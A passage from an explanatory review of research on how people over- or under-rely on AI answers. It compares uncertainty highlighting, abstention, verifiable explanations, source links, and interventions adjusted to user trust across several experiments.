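*SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for scoring the uncertainty of individual passages, describes how highlighting a few uncertain passages could lead readers to assume that someone has checked the rest. This assumption is most dangerous when a model repeats the same false claim in every answer, because methods that look for disagreement between answers then give the claim a very low uncertainty score. The participant who asked ChatGPT about grains of rice would have had no warning if the wrong board size had received a low uncertainty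 score.

Highlighting can also cost correct answers. Warren and colleagues cite a study in which it reduced overreliance but made people reject more correct responses.

### Declining to answer

An AI can also withhold answers when its confidence falls below a set level. If the AI in the worked example withheld its 20 doubtful answers, 72 of the remaining 80 would be correct, or 90%. People would accept about 6 wrong answers per 100 questions instead of 14. But the AI would also withhold 8 correct answers, about 7 of which people would have accepted. Whether people are better off depends on what they do about the 20 unanswered questions, which they must now answer alone or look up elsewhere.

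Declining to give advice on some decisions also affects how people treat the advice the AI does give. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had 455 people make eight financial decisions, such as choosing a credit card. People chose an option, saw the AI's advice and could then change their choice. For one group, the AI gave no advice on two of the middle four decisions. The instructions said that the AI would give advice when it was likely to be useful, but the researchers had picked the two decisions at random. On the last two decisions, everyone got a recommendation that differed from their first choice.

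| | AI always advised | AI sometimes declined |
|---|---|---|
| People who rated their financial skills highly: took the advice | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else: took the advice | 73.4% | 68.1% |

People who rated their skills highly responded differently from everyone else (p = 0.016), although the fall among everyone else was not significant by itself. Among those who rated their skills highly, the difference arose largely because the group that always got advice became less willing to take it over the session. Those who occasionally went without advice stayed receptive to it and found the tasks less mentally demanding. They did not report more confidence in the AI's recommendations, which counts against the idea that advice seemed better because it was scarce.

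All of the advice was sound, so the experiment did not test whether people reject bad advice. Self-described experts may have become better at recognizing good advice, or more willing to take any advice, in which case they would also accept more wrong answers. The AI also withheld advice at random, so the experiment cannot show what happens when an AI declines to answer because it is likely to be wrong.

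The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis judges whether a model declines when it should by measuring how often it guesses on factual questions that it cannot answer correctly. A model with a lower guessing rate can still get a larger share of its answers wrong. A model that knows 80 of 100 answers and guesses on half of the rest gives 10 wrong answers out of 90, or 11%. One that knows 40 and guesses on a tenth of the rest gives 6 wrong answers out of 46, or 13%. The rate also ignores correct answers that a model withholds, so a model that declined every question would score a perfect 0%.

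A model that often guesses may still assign probabilities that help identify its wrong answers. The models that Steyvers and colleagues tested gave wrong answers lower probabilities on average, though their explanations did little to show it. A developer could use such probabilities to decide when a model should hedge or decline to answer, but they would not help catch the false answers to which the model assigns the highest probabilities.

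## Sources and explanations that can be checked

Even without a warning that an answer is doubtful, a reader can catch a mistake by checking it. An explanation's *verifiability* is how much it helps a reader determine whether the answer is correct. A fluent, detailed explanation may not make the answer any easier to check, even if it accurately describes how the AI reached it.

Some researchers argue that an explanation helps prevent overreliance only if checking the answer with it takes less effort than solving the problem without it. They think explanations so often fail to do this because they don't make checking easy enough.

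### The choice between checking and relying

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) turned this argument into a cost-benefit model in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. In the model, a person who receives an AI's answer can either rely on it or engage with the task, by solving it alone or checking the AI's work. People weigh the costs of each strategy, such as time and effort, against its benefits, such as pay or the satisfaction of being right. They then choose the strategy that seems to offer the best balance, perhaps without noticing that they are doing so.

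This is close to the earlier account on which people check an answer only if the expected benefit, p × d × L, is greater than the effort, c. If people engage in whichever way is easier, then

c = the smaller of the effort of solving the task and the effort of checking the explanation

Suppose that the chance to catch a mistake is worth one minute of someone's time:

| | Time to solve alone | Time to check the explanation | Engages without it? | Engages with it? |
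|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task | 10 seconds | 5 seconds | Yes | Yes |
| Hard task, clear explanation | 4 minutes | 30 seconds | No | Yes |
| Hard task, laborious explanation | 4 minutes | 3 minutes | No | No |

The explanation changes what the person does only when the task is hard and the explanation is clear. Vasconcelos and colleagues think most earlier experiments did not test this case. In the LSAT experiment by Bansal and colleagues, for example, reading the AI's argument took about as much work as answering the question.

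### Five experiments with mazes

To vary the effort, Vasconcelos and colleagues had people find which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right about 80% of the time. Its usual explanation was a highlighted path from the start to that exit, which went through a wall when the AI was wrong. The five experiments had 731 participants in total, and the second and third also reused groups from earlier experiments.

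| What varied | New participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the maze | 340 | The highlighted path reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, with no clear effect in smaller ones |
| Highlighted path or written directions ("left, up, right…") | 170 | People accepted more wrong answers with written directions |
| How obvious the AI's mistake was | 31 | Nobody accepted a wrong answer when the path turned blue after crossing a wall |
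| Pay per correct maze (1 cent or 50 cents) | 114 | People accepted fewer wrong answers for 50 cents |
| Price of getting an explanation | 76 | People gave up more pay for explanations in harder mazes, and for highlighted paths than for written directions |

In the last experiment, people chose between doing a maze with only the AI's answer for 100 credits and doing it with an explanation for fewer credits. The lower offer rose or fell after each choice, and five choices gave a rough estimate of how many credits the explanation was worth to them. A highlighted path was worth about 17 credits more in a medium maze than in an easy one, and about 19 credits more than written directions.

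These results are good evidence that the effort of checking affects how often people accept wrong answers. The written directions contained the same path as the highlighting, but people who got them accepted about as many wrong answers as people who got no explanation. This is also some evidence against the idea that any explanation makes an answer more persuasive, although a chatbot's fluent prose might be more persuasive than a list of directions.

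Making answers easier to check seems to have reduced overreliance more than raising pay did. The published estimates appear to be in log-odds. If so, highlighting the path in the fourth experiment cut the odds of accepting a wrong answer by about 92%, and raising pay fiftyfold cut them by about 60%. Pay also has limits in tasks other than mazes. Shaw and Nave (2026) reportedly raised people's rejection of faulty AI advice from 20% to 42% by combining pay with feedback, which would mean people still accepted 58% of it.

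Vasconcelos and colleagues did not report how often people rejected correct answers. But in an exploratory analysis of the largest mazes, people who saw highlighted paths were more accurate overall, so with an AI that was right 80% of the time, the paths prevented more errors than they caused. A highlighted path is also unlikely to make anyone reject a correct answer, because a path that reaches the exit without crossing a wall proves the answer right.

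The mazes were unusually favorable to explanations, however, because every wrong answer came with a visible mistake and every correct answer came with a valid path. A chatbot can give a faulty argument for a correct answer, and a reader who checks that argument may reject the answer. The blue path is even further from ordinary use, because software that can detect where the AI crossed a wall could withhold the invalid path. The blue path does show that people reject an answer once they can see it is wrong, though only 15 people saw that path.

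Before the mazes, Vasconcelos and colleagues tried a task closer to what people do with chatbots. People answered questions about Wikipedia text, and the explanation highlighted the AI's answer in the passage. The researchers saw no large effect and stopped early. They suspect that highlighting saved little effort because even the hard version, with five paragraphs, was easy to skim for keywords. They may be right, but they proposed this reason after seeing the result. The model would be easier to test if researchers measured the effort of solving the task and of checking the AI's answer before they predicted whether an explanation would help.

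### Why most explanations don't allow checking

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations help people make decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer. It also argues that most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever the explanation.

Mazes have been compared with the problems that computer scientists call NP-complete. One such problem is to color the points of a network with three colors so that no two connected points have the same color. The time needed to find a solution can grow exponentially with the size of the network, but anyone can check a finished coloring by looking at each connection once. An AI that often makes mistakes is still useful for such a problem, because it does the slow search and leaves the person only a quick check.

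Checking an explanation is better for confirming an answer than for refuting it. A valid coloring proves that the network can be colored, but an invalid one proves only that this attempt failed. Similarly, a proposed path that crosses a wall does not show that the maze has no legal path to that exit. A person who finds a fault in an explanation has one less reason to believe the answer, but the answer may still be right.

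Unlike mazes, most tasks in experiments on AI explanations ask people to make judgments such as whether a defendant will reoffend or whether a hotel review is fake. The explanation typically shows which facts or words influenced the AI most, but not whether the AI's answer is correct. If the highlighted words fit the reader's hunch, they may strengthen it, and if they don't, the reader may explain the difference away. For some predictions, the information needed to check the answer doesn't exist yet.

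Fok and Weld therefore think it is largely irrelevant to a decision whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it describes how the AI really reached its answer. Faithfulness matters to a developer looking for flaws in the AI. But someone leaving a maze only needs a valid path, whether or not the AI used that path to choose the exit.

To support their argument, they classified 29 tasks from earlier studies by whether the explanations allowed verification and whether people and AI together did better than either alone. The explanations allowed verification in five tasks, and the combination did better in all five. It did not do better in 21 of the other 24. In the remaining three it did better, but people did just as well when shown only the AI's answer and confidence.

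The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were known, and some of those decisions are debatable. In one of the five successes, the experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people may have let the language model answer the questions they couldn't, without verifying anything.

An explanation can also be useful without proving an answer. In the experiment by Le and colleagues, nobody could verify a house's sale price, but people were better at distinguishing the AI's correct predictions from its wrong ones when they saw the evidence on all three price ranges. It is reasonable to argue that letting people verify an answer is the most dependable way for an explanation to help, but not the only way.

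### Whether people open the sources

For factual questions, a link to a good source could serve the same purpose as the highlighted path, because the reader only has to confirm the fact, not find it. A source can also supply a fact missing from the explanation, such as the size of a Go board.

In their controlled experiment, Kim and colleagues gave 308 American adults eight difficult factual questions with two possible answers each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. The researchers prepared the AI answers in 2024 with ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search engine, and presented them as coming from an invented AI called Theta. Half of these answers were wrong. Each person saw some answers alone, some with an explanation, some with three links to sources and some with both. They could open the links but were asked not to search the internet.

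The acceptance rates are as published. The other columns follow from them, assuming for the last column that the rates would stay the same with a better AI.

| What people saw | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers | d′ | Good judgments per 100 (AI right 50% of the time) | Good judgments per 100 (AI right 90% of the time) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | 45 | 63 |
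| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | 48 | 72 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | 53 | 69 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | 52 | 74 |

Two of the d′ values are negative because people accepted wrong answers more often than correct ones. The researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of pilot participants got right, so the wrong answers often seemed more plausible.

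Sources helped people distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. Adding sources to a bare answer lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 10 points and raised acceptance of correct ones by 6. When the answer already had an explanation, adding sources lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 6 points and raised acceptance of correct ones by about 2. Explanations, by contrast, raised acceptance of both correct and wrong answers.

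Giving sources without an explanation isn't always better than giving both. Adding an explanation to sources raised acceptance of correct answers by 6.5 points and of wrong answers by 8.7. Leaving out the explanation therefore improves users' accuracy only if the AI is right less than 57% of the time. Kim and colleagues likewise warn that sources alone could lower accuracy when the AI is much more accurate than its users.

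Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source, while 45 opened at least one every time they could. Participants opened a source for 26% of the answers that had them. They may have done so slightly less often when the answer also had an explanation (p = 0.09). In the medical experiment on hedges such as "I'm not sure, but", people clicked on sources only about 7% of the time, according to *Show me the evidence*, a 2026 study of fact-checking described below.

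When people opened a source, they rejected 37% of the wrong answers, compared with 24% when they had sources but didn't open them and about 20% when they had no sources. A little over half of the total benefit of sources on wrong answers therefore came from the quarter of cases in which someone opened a link. People weren't randomly assigned to open links, and those who did may already have had doubts.

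Even people who opened a source accepted 63% of the wrong answers. The links led to whole web pages, so readers had to find the relevant passage and sometimes do a calculation. People who opened a source spent 2.1 minutes on the question, compared with 1.1 minutes for those who did not. A link lets readers check an answer but may leave most of the effort to them.

Contradictions within an explanation are easier to check because the reader doesn't have to leave the page. One wrong answer was that Brazil has more than two thirds of South America's population, but the explanation gave the figures as about 213 million out of 430 million, which is roughly half. People accepted 70% of wrong answers with self-contradictory explanations and 83% of those with consistent ones (p = 0.002). They accepted 73% of wrong answers without an explanation, so contradictions did little more than cancel the explanations'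 persuasive effect.

This comparison is weaker than the one for sources. Only three explanations contradicted themselves, and those three questions may have been easier than the others. No explanation for a correct answer contradicted itself, so the experiment couldn't measure how many correct answers people would reject because of a contradiction in the explanation. Kim and colleagues suggest using software to detect and highlight contradictions, but people might then reject correct answers whose explanations contain harmless ones.

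### When a source does not support the claim

All the sources in Kim and colleagues' experiment were real and relevant, and they tended to be accurate. Participants could therefore use them to detect Theta's wrong answers, and 45 wrote that they had rejected an answer because it conflicted with its sources.

Kim and colleagues cite research from 2023 which found that popular AI search engines often made statements their sources did not support, and that ChatGPT invented sources. Their own experiment did not test either problem, but some participants said that sources made an answer more credible. An invented link looks the same as a real one to someone who doesn't open it, so it could make a wrong answer more persuasive without protecting most readers.

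For readers who do open the link, the effect depends on what they find:

- A source that contradicts the answer can reveal a mistake.
- A source that repeats the AI's mistake makes the reader more confident in it.
- A broken link or an irrelevant page says nothing about whether the answer is correct, but it may make the reader trust it less. In the think-aloud study, one participant became less confident after finding that some links didn't open or had no relevant content. If the answer is correct, this reaction could lead to underreliance.

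People who check sources can still end up agreeing with a wrong answer, even when a researcher is watching. In the think-aloud study, this happened in 4 of the 30 cases in which people checked sources. But people had checked sources in 7 of the 11 cases in which they answered correctly although ChatGPT was wrong.

### Evidence on the same screen

An interface can make checking easier by showing the evidence itself instead of a link. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 208 people and eight claims from fact-checking websites. For each claim, people saw a verdict from a small open model, Qwen2.5-14B, and its certainty as a percentage. They could click to see, in the same window, two documents on which the model had based its verdict.

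The model classified as false the claim that a windmill could spin until it fell apart without ever generating as much energy as it took to build. A reader could confirm this from a few lines in one document, which explained that the claim came from a misquotation and that, according to the original text, a windmill on a good site could generate that much energy in three years or less.

Almost everyone used the documents. Only 3 of the 208 participants never opened one, and 64% opened both documents for every claim. Some people also saw an explanation of the verdict or of the model's uncertainty, with quotes from the documents:

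| What people saw besides the verdict | Opened every document | Used correct verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 83% | 72.8% | 35.5% | 0.98 |
| Explanation of the verdict | 57% | 76.1% | 39.5% | 0.98 |
| Explanation of the uncertainty | 55% | 71.4% | 32.1% | 1.03 |

People who saw explanations opened fewer documents but distinguished the AI's correct verdicts from its wrong ones about as well as people who didn't. The explanations seem to have saved some reading without causing the overreliance found in other experiments. Warren and colleagues suggest that an explanation built around the evidence makes it easier to notice when the AI has misread that evidence.

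The percentages were less helpful. The researchers had chosen the claims so that correct verdicts were no more likely than wrong ones to have high certainty, but people still used 63% of high-certainty verdicts and 47% of low-certainty ones.

The experiment can't show how much the evidence helped, because everyone had access to it. Participants may have distinguished correct verdicts from wrong ones this well because their task was easier than in other experiments. They also had only two options, to use the AI's verdict or to "do more research". Choosing more research is a mild way to reject an answer, so people probably used fewer of the wrong verdicts (36%) than they would have if they had had to commit to true or false. They also chose more research for 27% of the correct verdicts.

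The documents were also easier to trust than what people find online. Warren and colleagues told participants to treat them as reasonably reliable and didn't say where they came from. Participants wanted to know the sources, and some tried to guess a document's reliability from its style or from whether it contained statistics. An AI that quotes a number from a bad source could therefore seem to have good evidence.

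In an early version of the task, people judged whether each claim was true. They often read the documents and ignored the AI, so the researchers changed the question. When evidence is this short and easy to read, people may not need an AI verdict. The AI may help mainly by finding the right documents, but a reader can't tell from two documents what the search has missed. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, people who read Wikipedia passages did worse when the search had missed a relevant sentence.

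### Whether better models give more verifiable explanations

Zhu and colleagues compared seven models and found little sign that explanations become easier to check as models improve. They scored explanations by balanced verifiability (v_bal), on which 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The raters were three language models: GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

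Three small models answered 75% to 88% of grade-school maths problems correctly, and their explanations scored between 0.76 and 0.80. Four more accurate models answered 93% to 98% correctly, but their explanations scored between 0.57 and 0.65. The more accurate models scored lower because the raters mostly accepted their wrong answers.

This supports the suspicion that a better AI's remaining mistakes are harder to catch. The better models probably failed on harder problems, where any explanation would be harder to judge, so the result doesn't show that they wrote worse explanations. They also made few mistakes. A model that is right 96% of the time gets only about 8 of 200 questions wrong, so a handful of answers can change its score a great deal. Llama 4 Maverick was a clear exception on competition maths, where it was right 90% of the time and had the highest score of all seven models,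 0.83.

Zhu and colleagues also tracked two small models through *post-training*, the stages in which developers turn a program that predicts text into a useful assistant. They conclude that post-training greatly improved accuracy but left verifiability flat. In their detailed figures, however, v_bal rose from the first stage to the last for both models on all four sets of questions, by 0.05 to 0.13.

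Most of that gain came early, when the models learned from example answers. They then trained on preferences between pairs of answers, and v_bal fell for both models on grade-school maths. The researchers suspect that preference training makes wrong answers sound more convincing. That is plausible, but the models also became more accurate at this stage, so their remaining mistakes were probably on harder problems.

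### Rewriting explanations

Zhu and colleagues then tried rewriting three small models' explanations without changing the answers. The table shows the change in v_bal for each method, from the least to the most favorable result among the three models.

| Method | Competition maths | Grade-school maths | General knowledge | Common misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbered steps | −0.01 to +0.03 | −0.05 to −0.02 | 0.00 to +0.04 | −0.01 to +0.02 |
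| Formal style | 0.00 to +0.03 | −0.04 to −0.02 | +0.01 to +0.03 | −0.01 to +0.01 |
| Shorter text | −0.02 to +0.02 | −0.08 to −0.06 | 0.00 to +0.04 | −0.01 to +0.03 |
| Comparison of several attempts | +0.02 to +0.06 | +0.03 to +0.08 | 0.00 to +0.04 | −0.07 to +0.01 |
| Outside fact-checks | not tested | not tested | +0.05 to +0.09 | +0.03 to +0.07 |

Changing the style of explanations did not reliably help. A clearer layout might make them easier to check, but it adds no information that could reveal a mistake.

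Matching the wording to the model's confidence did not help either. The researchers ranked the answers by confidence and rewrote the least confident ones to sound unsure, increasing the share from none to all. If the model's confidence had been a useful guide, hedging only some answers should have worked best. In most cases the best result came from hedging all of them or none, and the improvement was usually below 0.02. Hedges may do more for people, who can respond by looking up the answer, than for the raters, whose only options were yes and no.

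Comparing several attempts at the same problem worked for maths. A model compares the original answer with other attempts and notes where they agree and differ. It then rewrites the explanation to point out steps that may be wrong, but keeps the final answer. This works when separate attempts have errors in different places. If a calculation gives 14 in one attempt and 16 in the others, the reader knows which step to check.

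The raters improved mostly at rejecting wrong answers. Zhu and colleagues say that judgments of correct answers did not suffer, but on competition maths these were slightly worse for two of the three models. Llama 3.1 8B was the worse of the two. With easy and hard judgments weighted equally, raters did 11 points better on its wrong answers and 3 points worse on its correct ones. The losses would outweigh the gains only if the model were right on more than about 77% of these problems, and it was right on fewer than half.

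The method did not reliably help with factual questions. A model that has learned a false fact may repeat it in every attempt, leaving no disagreement to report.

One method for factual questions adds outside fact-checks to explanations. It lists the claims in an explanation and has a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, label each one correct, incorrect or impossible to verify. It then inserts a visible note after each claim not labeled correct. Raters became better at spotting wrong answers in most comparisons, and they judged correct answers about as well as before or better.

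This shows that missing information was a large part of the problem. It does not show that the method is practical, because someone with access to a stronger model could ask it the question directly. The notes also depend on the stronger model's information, so they resemble critiques more than evidence. A check against a reference work or a database would be more independent, but Zhu and colleagues did not test one.

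Language models made most of the judgments in this research, including all of those on the rewritten explanations. The 19 students judged only original explanations, all for competition maths problems. They were right 84% of the time when they saw just the answer and 81% when they also saw the explanation. They had passed a maths test to take part and had up to four minutes per problem, so many could probably work out the answer themselves. Language models that had to reply at once improved from 55% to 85% with the same explanations. The rewriting methods may therefore help people less than they help a model that has to reply at once.

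## Direct comparisons and selective use

Forcing people to think reduced acceptance of wrong answers in the meal experiment more than links to sources did on factual questions. These results cannot show which intervention is better, because the tasks, AI systems and participants all differed. Ranking interventions fairly requires testing several of them on the same questions, and only a few research teams have done so.

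### Three interventions on two tasks

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, asked 400 American crowdworkers to answer two hard LSAT questions and estimate from photos how many items were in two jars, one holding 403 chickpeas and the other 856 jellybeans. Participants answered alone, read advice from GPT-4o and then answered again. The researchers prepared good and bad advice for each question and randomly chose which kind a person saw.

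All of the advice came with a short explanation. One group saw it unchanged, and each of the others saw it with one of these changes:

- A *disclaimer* at the end of every piece of advice asked the reader to verify it.
- *Red shading* marked words to which the model had given a low probability.
- An *implicit answer* left out the conclusion. On the LSAT, the advice argued for an option without naming it, and for the jars it stopped before the last step of the calculation.

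The rates below cover only cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer. For the jars, advice counts as better if it would have improved the person's estimate, and as accepted if the person moved their estimate more than halfway towards it.

| | LSAT: accepted wrong advice | LSAT: rejected correct advice | Jars: accepted worse advice | Jars: rejected better advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
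| Unchanged advice | 56% | 34% | 61% | 20% |
| Disclaimer | 44% | 29% | 53% | 26% |
| Red shading | 38% | 48% | 58% | 20% |
| Implicit answer | 37% | 42% | 45% | 55% |

On the LSAT questions, shading and implicit answers both significantly reduced overreliance, but people also rejected more correct advice. The increase in rejected correct advice was not significant for either method, but with about 100 people per group answering two questions each, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. If the measured effects are accurate, shading breaks even when the AI is right in 56% of disagreements, and the implicit answer breaks even when it is right in 70%.

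Only the disclaimer reduced both kinds of error on the LSAT. Bo and colleagues measured appropriate reliance as acceptance of correct advice divided by acceptance of wrong advice, and the disclaimer raised this ratio from 1.17 to 1.62 (p = 0.04). This evidence is weak because the researchers made 12 such comparisons without correcting for multiple comparisons, and the other 11 were not significant. Their p-values also seem to be one-sided, since two identical rates get p = 0.5. If so, a two-sided test would give about 0.08 for the disclaimer.

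A fixed disclaimer, like a hedge on every answer, should only make people more reluctant to accept any answer, right or wrong. It may also have prompted some readers to recheck the argument, just as "I'm not sure" prompted people to search the web in the medical experiment, but chance would explain the result about as well.

The jars results show how an intervention can backfire when it adds work. People with the implicit answer had to finish the calculation themselves to find out what the AI recommended. They spent much longer on the advice, but the extra effort gave them no way to check the AI's number. They accepted better and worse advice equally often, 45% of the time, so their d′ was 0. The paper lists the drop in acceptance of better advice, from 80% to 45%, as not significant, which is hard to believe with groups of this size.

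None of the changes significantly affected accuracy on either task. Across all groups, people working alone answered 36% of the LSAT questions correctly, and 46% with advice. Someone who always knew whether to trust themselves or the AI would have reached 62%.

Shading had the opposite effect in the experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues. It made people accept more medical answers, both right and wrong. The bar and diagram in that experiment lowered people's confidence in their own final answers, but the shading did not. The same kind of signal can apparently warn people in one interface and reassure them in another.

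### Another comparison with LSAT questions

Explanations did much better in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026). The researchers divided 80 students in technical and scientific fields into groups of 20 and gave each student ten LSAT questions with predictions from ChatGPT-5, six of which were correct.

| What people saw | Agreed with correct predictions | Chose the right answer when the AI was wrong | All questions correct |
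|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Expert-written explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

ChatGPT-5's explanations improved the results in both columns, and the students who read them were the only group to score above the AI's own 60%. Students accepted at most 52.5% of wrong predictions when they saw explanations and at most 72.5% when they saw only the prediction. These figures are upper bounds because some students may have rejected the AI's answer but chosen another wrong one.

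The evidence that explanations helped when the AI was wrong is weaker than Cohen and colleagues suggest. They report the same test statistic for accuracy in these cases as for overall accuracy, which is probably a copying error. By a rough calculation, the 20-point gain is about two and a half standard errors, but this treats the answers as independent even though each student gave four of them.

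This result and the one from Bo and colleagues conflict less than they seem to. In the 2024 experiment everyone got an explanation, so the researchers measured what a disclaimer or shading adds to one. The students' experiment measured what an explanation adds to a bare prediction. An explanation could improve greatly on a bare prediction even if adding a disclaimer helps little.

Bansal and colleagues, by contrast, found no gain in accuracy from explanations on LSAT questions. The most likely reason ChatGPT-5's explanations helped is that they were not one-sided. The prompt asked for a sentence or two on each of the four options, and the researchers showed the output unedited. Students who read all four had something close to evidence for every option, the format that did best in the house-price experiment by Le and colleagues. The expert-written explanations, taken from Bansal and colleagues,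 helped less.

The AI's mistakes differed too. The researchers in 2024 deliberately obtained arguments for wrong options, whereas ChatGPT-5 made its own mistakes. A model told to defend a wrong option will make the best case it can, but a model that describes all four options may describe the right one well enough for a reader to notice that it is right. Participants' incentives also differed. Students earned 10 shekels for every correct answer, while crowdworkers could earn at most 26 cents in bonuses for the whole session.

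On a visual task, the explanations no longer had an advantage. Another 100 students were given puzzles in which they picked the missing panel of a pattern from eight choices. They solved 24.6% of the puzzles alone and between 53.5% and 60.5% with AI help, with no significant differences between the forms of help. When the AI's prediction was wrong, students who read a language model's explanation chose the right panel 16.2% of the time, compared with 37.5% for students who saw a probability for each panel (p = 0.055 across all forms of help). The explanations and the probabilities came from different models, which made different mistakes, so even this comparison is not quite direct.

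*Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) compared six kinds of support, including text explanations, confidence levels and AI-written questions, in a task of planning meals for people with diabetes. The 108 participants first answered alone and then saw the AI's answer without any support. They gave up 94 of the 203 correct answers they had given on questions the AI got wrong. The study can't settle how the six kinds of support rank, because each group had only 18 people and the paper contradicts itself about which kinds improved accuracy. It credits visual explanations with a gain in one passage and reports no gain from them in the next.

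Raees and Papangelis found mixed results across their review too, and noted that researchers often don't measure task difficulty or users' expertise. Both factors could change which intervention works best.

### Intervening only when an error is likely

As with hedging, an intervention that does harm when applied to every answer may help when applied only to doubtful ones. Intervention A from the earlier example lowers acceptance of wrong answers by 20 points and of correct answers by 10.

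Suppose that software applies it only to answers that look doubtful, and that this covers a share h of the wrong answers and a share f of the correct ones. With p for the AI's accuracy, and G and L for the falls in acceptance of wrong and correct answers, the intervention now helps if

h / f > p / (1 − p) × L / G

For A, the right-hand side is 2 when the AI is right 80% of the time, so the software has to flag wrong answers at more than twice the rate it flags correct ones. The AI in the example flagged 60% of its wrong answers and 10% of its correct ones, a ratio of 6. Applied only to the flagged answers, A would prevent 2.4 errors per 100 answers and cause 0.8. If the AI were right 95% of the time, the ratio would have to exceed 9.5, and with the same flagging rates A would cause slightly more errors than it prevented.

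Cohen and colleagues calculated how a similar rule would have performed on the visual puzzles. The rule accepted the AI's choice without asking the student if the AI's top-rated panel had a probability at least 10 percentage points higher than the runner-up's. Otherwise, it kept the student's answer. This would have raised accuracy from 60.5% to 69.5%.

The gain came entirely from using more of the AI's correct answers (95.0% instead of 75.8%). When the AI was wrong, the rule gave the right answer slightly less often than the students had (31.2% against 37.5%). No student worked under this rule, and people who know they will see only doubtful cases may treat them differently.

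### Adjusting to the user's trust

A designer can also intervene when the user, rather than the answer, is likely to cause trouble. In Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), *Adjust for Trust*, people worked through 30 problems in the same way:

1. They chose an answer alone.
2. They saw the AI's prediction and its confidence, and could change their answer.
3. They learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

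The rating determined what happened on the next problem. After a rating of 4 or lower, the AI added a supporting explanation, which argued for its prediction. After a 9 or 10, it added a counter-explanation, which kept the prediction but gave one or two reasons it might be wrong. Some groups got a pause instead.

Graduates answered two-option science questions, and doctors chose between four diagnoses. The AI was simulated and was 71% accurate, or 64% in a version that overstated its confidence. Trust strongly affected how people used it. Doctors accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

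| Intervention | Used when trust was | Effect at those moments |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting explanation | Low | Underreliance fell by 13–31% and accuracy rose by 10–19% |
| Counter-explanation | High | Overreliance fell by 10–23% and accuracy rose by 8–20% |
| "AI is thinking" for 10 seconds before the prediction | Low | No clear benefit |
| 10-second wait after the prediction | High | Fewer wrong reliance decisions and higher accuracy |

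The ranges cover three settings: diagnosis, and science questions with each of the two versions of the AI. The researchers tested the pauses only on science questions. In the two settings where they tested supporting explanations and counter-explanations together, each shown at a different level of trust, the combination gave the highest accuracy and the fewest wrong reliance decisions over the whole session.

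Timing seems to have mattered. Doctors who saw a supporting explanation with every prediction became less accurate than doctors who saw none. Counter-explanations shown every time helped less than targeted ones, and with the overconfident AI, highly trusting people did worse with constant counter-explanations than with no intervention.

A final experiment replaced the simulated AI with Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta, and gave 30 people both kinds of explanation depending on their trust. Another 30 got neither.

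| | No intervention | Adjusted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Trust low: rejected correct predictions | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Trust high: accepted wrong predictions | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Trust low or high: final answer correct | 58.4% | 67.8% |

Across low and high trust combined, overreliance and underreliance added up to 83.5% without the intervention and 68.2% with it. The gap between people's acceptance of correct and wrong predictions therefore grew from about 16 to 32 percentage points. Accepting more or fewer predictions of both kinds equally would not have widened this gap.

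These results are promising but tentative. The analysis counts decisions, and a few people with very low or very high trust made many of them. When Srinivasan and Thomason averaged by person instead, the trends were similar, but most groups had fewer than 10 people left at a given level of trust. Trust also developed during the session, so the interventions could have changed who was in the low-trust and high-trust comparisons. The 15-second wait before people could act on a supporting explanation may also have helped by itself.

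### What targeting by trust changes

A user's trust rating gives little information about whether the AI's next answer is wrong. It can still help decide who should get an intervention, because the same intervention prevents more errors among people who accept nearly every answer than among those who are already suspicious.

Suppose the effects of intervention A on the invented AI's users are averages over two equally common states, high trust and low trust. The AI is right 80% of the time in both. When trust is high, users accept 98% of correct answers and 90% of wrong ones, and A lowers these rates by 3 and 30 percentage points. When trust is low, they accept 82% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones, and A lowers these rates by 17 and 10 points. A supporting explanation at low trust would instead raise them by 10 and 6 points.

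| Per 100 answers | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Good judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 14.0 | 8.0 | 78.0 |
| A on every answer | 10.0 | 16.0 | 74.0 |
| A only when trust is high | 11.0 | 9.2 | 79.8 |
| A when trust is high, supporting explanation when it is low | 11.6 | 5.2 | 83.2 |

Limiting A to moments of high trust keeps three quarters of its benefit and avoids most of its harm. Only the combination is clearly better than accepting every answer, which would give 80 good judgments. Most of the combination's gain comes from the supporting explanations, because when an AI is usually right, people have more chances to reject a correct answer than to accept a wrong one.

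This requires the system to know how much the user trusts it before the user decides. Srinivasan and Thomason asked people to rate their trust after every problem and told them the right answer each time. Few people would tolerate such frequent questions from a chatbot, and a chatbot cannot always supply the right answer. They also tried to infer trust from the record of each session, such as how often the AI had recently been right. The best of five methods produced estimates that had a correlation of 0.51 with people's ratings.

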